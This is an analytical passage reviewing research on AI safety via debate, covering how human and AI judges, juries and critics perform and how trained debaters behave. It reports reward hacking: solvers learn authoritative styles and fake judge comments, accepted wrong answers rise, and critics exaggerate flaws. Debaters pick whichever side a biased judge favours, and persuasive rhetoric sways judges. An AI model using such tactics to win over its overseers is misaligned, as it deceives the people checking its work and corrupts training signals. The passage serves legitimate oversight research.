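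AI judges were given the same debates. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues told it to adopt a participant's demographic background and beliefs about COVID-19, and told the debaters about this persona. It is unclear why a model would be more accurate than the participants it imitates, and until someone explains this, the result is probably not a good reason to rely on such judges.

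### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that most people know little about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research into them and then decided they were not viable. Carro and colleagues first asked participants a more general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half the participants in each experiment were wrong about the general question.

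Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not experts, and no text was hidden from them. Each participant saw only one debate. The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result rests on 92 people who judged a debate alone, and the consultancy result on 80.

Of the 92 people who saw a debate, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. It is more informative to look at who changed their minds:

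| | Started wrong | Changed to right | Started right | Changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54 | 19 | 38 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 39 | 16 | 41 | 18 |

People whose first answer was wrong were more than three times as likely to change it after a debate as people whose first answer was right. With a lone adviser, people changed their answers at about the same rate whether they had been right or wrong, as one would expect if they mostly followed the adviser. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

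The debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51.3%. Some of the debate group's improvement could therefore be a return to the average, but that would not explain why people changed wrong answers so much more often than right ones. The debate group finished at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. The experiment is good evidence that debate helped people correct themselves, but weaker evidence that debate leaves people more accurate than a single adviser does.

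Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people saw a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The 58.4% score was not statistically significantly different from guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests), so this experiment does not establish any transfer.

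Carro and colleagues point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% people scored on the question they had just heard debated. But the margin of error on this comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with both complete transfer and no transfer.

### Votes and discussions

A developer could ask several people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues estimated the effect of voting by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three after the experiments. The members of each group had seen the same debate but had not voted together.

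With a simple majority vote, the groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result among the human judges. The two methods ended only two groups apart, so it isn't really clear from this experiment which is better. There is some reason to expect weighting to help, though. In data pooled from several of the experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

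That 61.3% also suggests that voting itself added only a little. Most of the improvement seems to have come from hearing the debate.

Real discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In one experiment, small groups talked online for three to ten minutes after judging the debate separately. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose by about three points, which was not statistically significant. Collecting separate votes would probably be cheaper and no less accurate.

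### Judges who may know the answer already

The results for AI judges were much less consistent. Carro and colleagues first gave them no instructions about what to believe. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite a significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Consultancy was no better for Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

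Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their AI judges had probably seen many of the relevant facts in training. If a judge already gets 85% of questions right, a debate can correct at most the other 15%, and it also exposes the judge to a fluent case against every correct answer. A judge answering questions about a text it can't see starts near 50% and has much more to gain.

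In the study by Kenton and colleagues, AI judges also gained little or nothing from debate when there was no hidden text. The researchers suggest that training might partly explain this, since models get a lot of practice at answering questions directly and probably much less at judging debates. If so, training the judges might help, but debaters could still argue persuasively for false answers.

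To get AI judges who started with wrong answers, Carro and colleagues told some of them to hold a false general belief and others to hold a true one. The effect on Sonnet 4 was striking:

| Instruction to Sonnet 4 | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Hold the false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11.0% | 21.0% |

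When only one adviser argued, the judge moved towards that adviser's side. After a debate, the judge mostly kept its initial belief, perhaps because it could always find support for that belief in the transcript. Other models did better as judges. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had been told to hold the false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

The models had instructions to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may therefore have been playing its assigned role rather than stating what it believed. This makes the experiments a poor guide to what would happen if an AI judge were sincerely mistaken.

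Panels of AI judges did not reliably solve the problem. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to switch sides when they were right than when they were wrong. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but these judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the panels from three to seven judges did not significantly change final accuracy.

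### A critic who is better than the judge

Debate can still help a judge who sees the whole problem, if the critic is better at spotting wrong answers. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model wrote a solution, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are about patterns in coloured grids. A computer could check the answers to both.

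Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. This matters because a lone adviser tends to make judges agree with it.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same three researchers added mathematics problems. The table gives the macro-F1 scores from this update. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution but no further argument for or against it.

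| Task | Debater and judge | Consultancy | Answer only | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.719 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.692 | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.690 |
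| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate improved gpt-oss's judgments on mathematics by 6.4 points over consultancy, but it did not improve on showing the judge the answer alone. The lone adviser in consultancy had made the judge worse, and adding a critic only reversed that loss. For the smallest Qwen judge on mathematics, debate also looks helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. In four of the eight rows, debate beats both alternatives by about five points or more.

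In the first five pairings, on code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was with the answer alone, but not when they were about equally good. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, so that advantage doesn't account for the difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The pairings where debate helped also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain part of the pattern.

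The judge also has to check the critic's argument, not just summarise it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. Where debate helped, judges had done this in at least 91% of full debates. The smaller gpt-oss judge had done it in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. So hearing a second opinion can make a judge less careful, which would matter a great deal if the critic were trying to deceive it.

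Even the better judges may have relied on the critic too much. In the pairings where debate helped, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's. In a later analysis, Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This is probably due in part to critics making their mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of what looked like judging was likely "just rubber stamping", even though they had told the judge to check everything for itself.

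### One objection or a long exchange

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that removing all later speeches did not measurably change the scores, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A second lone adviser was not a good substitute for a critic and did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's score on the programming problems. A developer who only wants to grade answers could ask for one solution and one critique, which would be much cheaper than a full debate.

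This is rather different from the theory of debate, in which the back-and-forth helps mainly by narrowing the dispute to a step that the judge can check. The tasks may explain the difference. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can often test that input immediately, which leaves nothing to narrow down. Also, nobody had trained the models to hide their mistakes. Later rounds might matter more when a flaw is buried deep in a long argument.

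A commenter on the online version objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted the objection and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debate in training. The objection seems right about competition. The experiments are good evidence for getting a second opinion, but they don't show that opposed interests make that opinion better.

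The same commenter worried that macro-F1, which rewards judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions, might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate still beat consultancy in the five cases where it had done so before, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the gain was 2.5 points in accuracy, compared with 15.5 in macro-F1. So the direction of the results is fairly robust, but their size depends heavily on the measure.

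A developer who wants to train models with debate also needs to know whether honest debaters score better than dishonest ones. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose a measure based on the difference between agents' scores. They argue that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight protocols, and that researchers need a common way to compare protocols.

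The judge's own ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues held debates between models of varying ability about questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' success rate did not change with their capability. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that a good overseer might remain effective against very persuasive debaters, though they assumed that both debaters would faithfully oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, did find that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate.

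### Judges who can check a few facts

In an informal experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a judge did worse when it could check some of the debaters' claims. The experimenter wrote descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, then had an honest and a dishonest debater argue over each question three times. The debaters could read the descriptions, but the judge could not. To check claims, the judge could send a limited number of queries to another model, which had the text and reported whether the text supported a statement, contradicted it or did not address it.

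| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (70 billion parameters) | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The figures are the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that result is from only 39 debates.

One cause was that the checking model gave misleading answers. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but did not mention a dispute. The checking model answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. Misleading answers accounted for about 60% of the cases in which the larger judge was right without checks but wrong with them. A better checking model would presumably avoid many of these errors.

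The smaller judge more often chose to check a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. When the checking model confirmed the statement, the judge took this as a sign that the debater was right in general. This accounted for about 80% of the cases in which checking had led the judge to the wrong answer, and it would be harder to fix because the checking model had answered correctly. In the halving game, the debaters' moves lead the judge to a transaction that decides the dispute. These judges, by contrast, had to choose what to check, and neither debater could stop them from wasting a check on an irrelevant detail.

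## Predictable errors in judges, and what juries can correct

In the debates about fictional worlds, the smaller judge kept making the mistake of checking a true but irrelevant statement and then trusting whichever debater had made it. Nobody had trained the dishonest debater to exploit this. A debater that learned of the habit could fill its speeches with such statements, and would probably win more often however weak its case.

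This is an example of systematic error, which pushes a judge's verdicts in the same direction whenever the same circumstances come up. Random error, such as a tired judge misreading a sentence here and there, sometimes hurts one debater and sometimes the other. Debaters can't plan around random errors, and asking more judges averages them out, but systematic errors remain and a debater can learn to rely on them.

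### When it pays to argue the false side

Suppose two AI systems debate the cause of a factory fire, and the winner earns one point. The judge reads carelessly and picks the true explanation only 70% of the time, but his mistakes are random. Arguing for the truth then earns 0.7 points on average, and arguing for the false explanation earns 0.3, so if the debaters can choose what to argue, both should prefer the truth. A developer can get better verdicts by having nine such judges vote, since the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

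Now suppose the judges also like simple stories. In one fire out of five, the truth is complicated, perhaps because three safety devices failed at once, and the false explanation is that a single careless worker caused the fire. In these cases the judges' preference lowers the honest debater's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, to 45%, so the false side is now the better one to argue. The honest debater can't tell the simple story instead, because it is false.

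The table shows how often the true explanation wins if each judge votes independently.

| | One judge | Nine judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 70% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Random error and a preference for the simple story | 45% | 38% | 16% |

The first row illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in the eighteenth century. The same mathematics explains why adding judges makes the outcome worse in the second row, where each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

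A single judge is still right 65% of the time across all fires, so an experimenter who measured only this average could miss the problem.

A judge's systematic errors do the most damage when debaters can exploit them more easily to defend a false answer than a true one. A bias toward technical language does less damage if both debaters can use such language, because their advantages roughly cancel out. An honest debater who refuses to use jargon may still lose, but the bias doesn't give either debater a reason to prefer the false answer.

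Professional experience doesn't reliably remove systematic error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports an estimate by Rambachan that at least 20% of court judges make systematic mistakes when they predict the risk of misconduct. Other research in the review suggests that judges give too much weight to the information that stands out most.

### Rhetoric that moves human judges

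Liu and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the style of an argument could change people's verdicts when the facts stayed the same. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each participant read one debate, without having read the story, and said who was guilty. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

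In most of the debates, one debater used a style meant to exploit a particular weakness in human judgement. That debater introduced a framing early so that later evidence might not dislodge it (anchoring), argued fallaciously, used professional-sounding jargon, or wrote more. The debater accusing the culprit used the style in half of these debates, and the other debater used it in the rest. This let Liu and colleagues separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

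The analysis covered 369 participants. Compared with a debate in which neither side used it, the altered style shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the style from one debater to the other would therefore shift verdicts by about 17 points.

That is a large effect for judges who did little better than guessing. Participants named the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second, which suggests an overall accuracy not far above one half. If the honest debater starts with such a small advantage, a liar who gains 8.6 points from style alone could easily become the favourite. But the same styles also helped honest debaters, so the experiment shows that verdicts depend partly on something other than the truth, not that liars tend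 to win.

It is also unclear which styles worked. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for extra length, and none of the four was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues first showed each altered debate to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric already selected for persuasiveness, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But training a debater against human judges would also select whatever persuades them, probably much more thoroughly, so the figure might be too low for that case. The models in this experiment used the styles because Liu and colleagues told them to, although Kenton and colleagues found models learning to exploit an AI judge during training.

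Some participants seem to have resisted the biased styles. The 88 who correctly identified which side was using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Warning judges about these styles might therefore help, but participants were asked to identify the biased side only after giving their verdicts, and people who have already rejected a side may be quicker to call it manipulative.

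Participants who explained their verdicts by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and those who gave other explanations were right 46% of the time. This may only mean that the physical evidence was clearer in some stories than in others. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they decide. They note that similar checklists have made human adjudicators more consistent, but they did not test one for AI debate.

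### Speaking order and the judge's leanings

The difference between 63% and 41% could come from a strong bias towards the first speaker or from differences between the stories. Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser always speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the first pair may just have been easier to solve.

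Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found the opposite bias in an AI judge. The second debater had an advantage when it could read its opponent's latest speech before writing its own. It then had one more chance to attack than the first debater, who couldn't answer its last speech.

Designers can deal with order effects fairly easily once they know about them, by having both debaters write at the same time or by showing the judge each pair of speeches in both orders. A judge's preference for simple stories is much harder, because the designer would have to know in advance which stories were too simple.

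Carro and colleagues studied questions with no known answer, such as moral dilemmas and disputes of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, in different words, kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. Then they described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution was told the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

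The models tended to choose the side the judge would like, even when they had consistently taken the other side before. Nobody had trained them to win debates for this experiment. If models behave the same way on factual questions, two debaters who know that the judge holds a false belief would both have a reason to choose the false side, and neither would be keen to correct the judge. Assigning the sides prevents this, but then one debater has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

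The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. That support seems weak to the extent that AI models share moral opinions, because the judge was also a language model. Despite instructions to be objective, it may have agreed with the positions that the debaters believed rather than responded to how they argued. However, when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as better, particularly in clarity and relevance. So a judge who treats a clear, relevant argument as a sign of sincerity may be making another systematic error.

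### A rule that allows for some human error

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers systematic human error a weak point for debate. Buhl and colleagues also list good human input among the things debate needs to work. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests how a protocol might tolerate some of this error. He assumes that people get no more than a small fraction of questions wrong, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones.

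Under his rule, the critic may mark up to 1% of questions as ones people would get wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the critic can replace the human answer with its own. The proposer can then win only if its argument would still hold if any 1% of the human answers were wrong.

Suppose the proposer says a bridge is safe because an engineer would approve one particular weld. The critic marks the question about that weld, and the proposer loses. If the proposer instead offers many separate inspections, and the critic cannot mark enough of them to change the conclusion, the proposer wins. A false conclusion that depends on real human errors should fail, because the critic can mark the questions that people would get wrong and correct the answers. But the debate will also reject true conclusions that rest on only a few judgements.

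Irving points out a serious ambiguity in this rule, which is what the 1% is a percentage of. It might mean 1% of the questions people normally face. But trained debaters could steer their arguments towards very unusual questions, and people might get all of those wrong while still being right about 99% of the questions they normally face.

The rule could also be too harsh on honest proposers. Wei Dai observed in a comment on the post that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If the critic can choose what to mark after hearing the topic, it can mark every relevant question. An honest proposer will then lose unless it can prove its claim without human judgement.

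The alternative is to allow errors in 1% of the questions that trained debaters reach. Developers can find out what those questions are by watching the debates. But it is much harder to believe that people get 99% of them right, because debaters who benefit from human error will look for questions that produce it.

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise the tolerance until the debates stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", and it does seem unsatisfactory to base a safety margin on how much caution still allows useful progress.

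Irving also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and the full list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. He suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start of the debate and asking it about each question as it comes up. The designers would test the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure it did not mark too many. The copy would still have to work out a great many of its objections in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

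### What a diverse jury could add

Another remedy is to use several judges with different weaknesses. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued for this in a 2026 paper on what they call judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

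A diverse jury might help because a debater can exploit a single judge's predictable errors. Suppose a dishonest debater could support a false conclusion with any of 1,000 false statements, and a given judge would believe 100 of them. A debater who knows that judge's habits will pick one of the 100 and win every time, even though the judge is right about 90% of the statements.

If three judges have unrelated weaknesses, a majority of them will believe only about 28 of the statements. With nine such judges, the number falls to about one. But if all nine judges have the same weakness, the debater can still choose from 100.

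A diverse jury can protect against a debater who searches for weaknesses in the judges, but it may have to be quite large. Three judges would reduce the error rate on randomly chosen statements from 10% to 2.8%, but this would not help against a debater who could find a statement among the 2.8% that the jury still gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues reportedly consider it crucial that a jury can withstand the worst claims debaters can find, not just typical ones.

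### Judges who are wrong together

The benefit of a jury depends on how far its members' errors coincide. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, a study of small language models as judges, give a formula for this. Suppose there are *K* judges, each of whom errs with probability *ε*, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*. The variance of the panel's error, roughly how much the share of mistaken judges varies from one question to the next, is then

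*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*.

Doubling the number of judges halves the variance if their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), but has no effect if they always err together (*ρ* = 1). Between these extremes, the variance stays above *ρε*(1 − *ε*) however many judges there are. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, nine judges give the same variance as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand give the same variance as just under two. The same limit applies to scientific papers that share a dataset.

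Even this formula is somewhat optimistic about debate. It treats the correlation as fixed, but judges who usually err on different questions may still share a few weaknesses, and a debater can concentrate on those. It also doesn't predict which side the majority will favor. In the factory fire example, each judge votes independently after the debate, and the larger panels do worse.

Laddha and colleagues had 16 small models judge whether other models had answered questions correctly, mostly in mathematics, science and general reasoning. They took the five best judges and tried all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If the three judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time, but the judges made the same mistakes, which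 removed nearly all of the potential benefit.

These judges were given the reference answer and did not hear a debate, so their task was much easier than a debate judge's. A computer program decided which verdicts counted as correct, and Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misclassified a small fraction of problems. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore have been errors by the program.

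A second comparison had a similar result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested juries that took the median of several AI judges' scores, and none was reliably more accurate than the best single judge on any test set. This is a demanding standard, since an experimenter can identify the best judge only after grading every judge's verdicts. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best might still prefer a jury to avoid the risk of picking a bad one. In Laddha and colleagues' experiment, even the worst of the ten juries was less than one point behind the best judge.

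Mixing different models may help more than adding copies of the same model, at least when judges discuss a case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, minority judges on panels of copies gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On the mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of minority judges with a wrong answer corrected it, while 11.1% of those with the right answer gave it up. The judges' varied personas may have contributed to this difference.

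It is less clear whether people and AI models on the same jury would have sufficiently different weaknesses. The altered debates in Liu and colleagues' experiment had all swayed at least one AI model, and on average they swayed people too, so the two seem to share at least some weaknesses.

These experiments do not test the strongest version of the argument for diverse juries. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of human judges improved when they voted, but each AI panel consisted of copies of the same model, and when most of the copies started with the same false belief, voting preserved it. The researchers also assigned the debaters the statements they argued for. A proper test would let the debaters look for false claims that most of a diverse jury would believe, and then have the jury vote.

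## What AI debaters learn when they are trained to win

Training can find false claims that a judge would believe, even if the debater doesn't plan to look for them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that earned more reward more likely. If the reward is a judge's verdict, winning arguments become more common, whether they win because they are right or because they appeal to one of the judge's errors.

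Training to win can turn a small flaw in a judge into a serious one. Suppose a model solves mathematics problems. The judge accepts 60% of its ordinary solutions, and 60% of them are right. In 2% of its solutions, the model writes in an authoritative style that the judge always accepts, although only 30% of these solutions are right. An experimenter who tested the untrained model would hardly notice the flaw. Now suppose that in each round of training, each style's share of the solutions grows in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. After ten rounds, the model uses the authoritative style 77% of the time. The judge accepts 91% of all solutions, up from 61%, but the share that are right has fallen from 59% to 37%.

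Experiments with untrained debaters are therefore weak evidence about the fourth condition, that competitors find and adopt the strategies the rules reward. Training might teach debaters to use the honest strategies in the theorems or to exploit the judge's mistakes, depending on which are easier to find. For this reason, Lechner and colleagues argue that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

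### When reward rises and accuracy doesn't

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using AI judges' verdicts as the reward. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer, and there was no critic. The table shows results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 problems kept out of training.

| Judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after | Correct before training | Correct after |
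|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

The wrong solutions that judges accepted were often fluent and nearly right. For example, the best judge accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

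The smaller model also made no detectable gain when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges don't fully explain its failure to improve. But its accuracy stayed near a third with that reward, instead of falling to 2% as it did with the judges. The larger model gained about five percentage points when rewarded for correct answers and made no detectable gain when rewarded by the judges.

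Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so a judge can be exploited even when it isn't weaker than the model. The 7-billion-parameter judge was about 15 times as large as the smaller model, yet it went from accepting 16% of that model's wrong answers to accepting 47%. Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to be fooled less by the end. Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to tell whether the judge's ability matters more than its advantage over the model.

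Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge's decisions are used for training, wrongly accepting a bad solution does more damage than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. In the three pairings of their first paper where debate helped, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected correct ones. The researchers did not train any models, but accepting fewer wrong solutions ought to help in training.

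### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with much more capable models. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured. They trained a single model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both sides of a debate about competition mathematics. A round of the game goes as follows:

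1. The model reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. It can reason in private for as long as it likes, but the critique itself has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest.
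4. Training adjusts the model in both roles, but the judge never changes.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The other model started slightly below this level but soon overtook it, so the judge became the weaker of the two, as a human supervisor might. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the solver directly for being right. In another comparison, the judge read the solution without a critique.

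In an online summary, Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only the solver's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer, who may mislead the judge as long as the solver learns to be right. So they care mainly about the solver's accuracy, whereas most earlier experiments measured the judge's. On held-out problems, it peaked at these levels:

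| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 77.30% with correct answers, 72.63% with the judge's unaided verdicts, and 74.74% when a critic was added. The critic therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 percentage points lost by relying on a judge, or about 45%.

This 45% is quite uncertain. The gap is so small that a one-point change in the debate result would shift the estimate by about 21 percentage points. There were also only four runs with a critic, three without and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

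### Why stability matters more than two points

Kenton and colleagues think the judge's stable performance matters more than the higher peak, and they seem to be right. Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward kept rising. A developer would get 72.6% only by stopping training at the peak, and finding the peak requires the correct answers. On a task without known answers, the developer would see only the rising reward, which looks like progress. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so training for too long did much less harm.

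The Matthews correlation coefficient measured the judge's performance. It is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge who accepts almost everything scores close to 0 even if most solutions are correct. The score fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

The transcripts suggest why. Without a critic, the solver learned to state its conclusions authoritatively and to add fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not learn these tricks, and the judge kept checking the mathematics step by step.

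Persuasion may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge may make much the same exploitable errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a solver could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all of them.

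Part of the stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, which may have delayed exploitation. But two other attempts to protect the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, exploitation came even faster. Requiring short, numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline.

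Kenton and colleagues also looked for the possible cycle between honesty and lying described in the 2018 paper. They paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in training and found no obvious cycles. The solver stopped clearly improving after about 40% of training and the critic after about 25%. Because the paired versions were never far apart, the test may not rule out slow cycles. The solver and critic did adapt to each other, unlike the prover that Guan and Hou trained, but it is unclear why they settled below the accuracy that correct answers made possible.

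### What the critic learned

The result depended on the word limit. Without it, the critic exploited the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces that advantage, but it also restricts honest criticism. If a subtle error takes more words to explain than the limit allows, the judge may never understand it, even though the critic has found it.

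Even with a limit, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems and called minor flaws catastrophic, though it also pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a pressing limitation, even though they would discard the critic after training.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning in private and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. One critique then protected it much less well, but letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level that the stronger judge had reached with a critique alone. In preliminary experiments, a reply had not helped the stronger judge.

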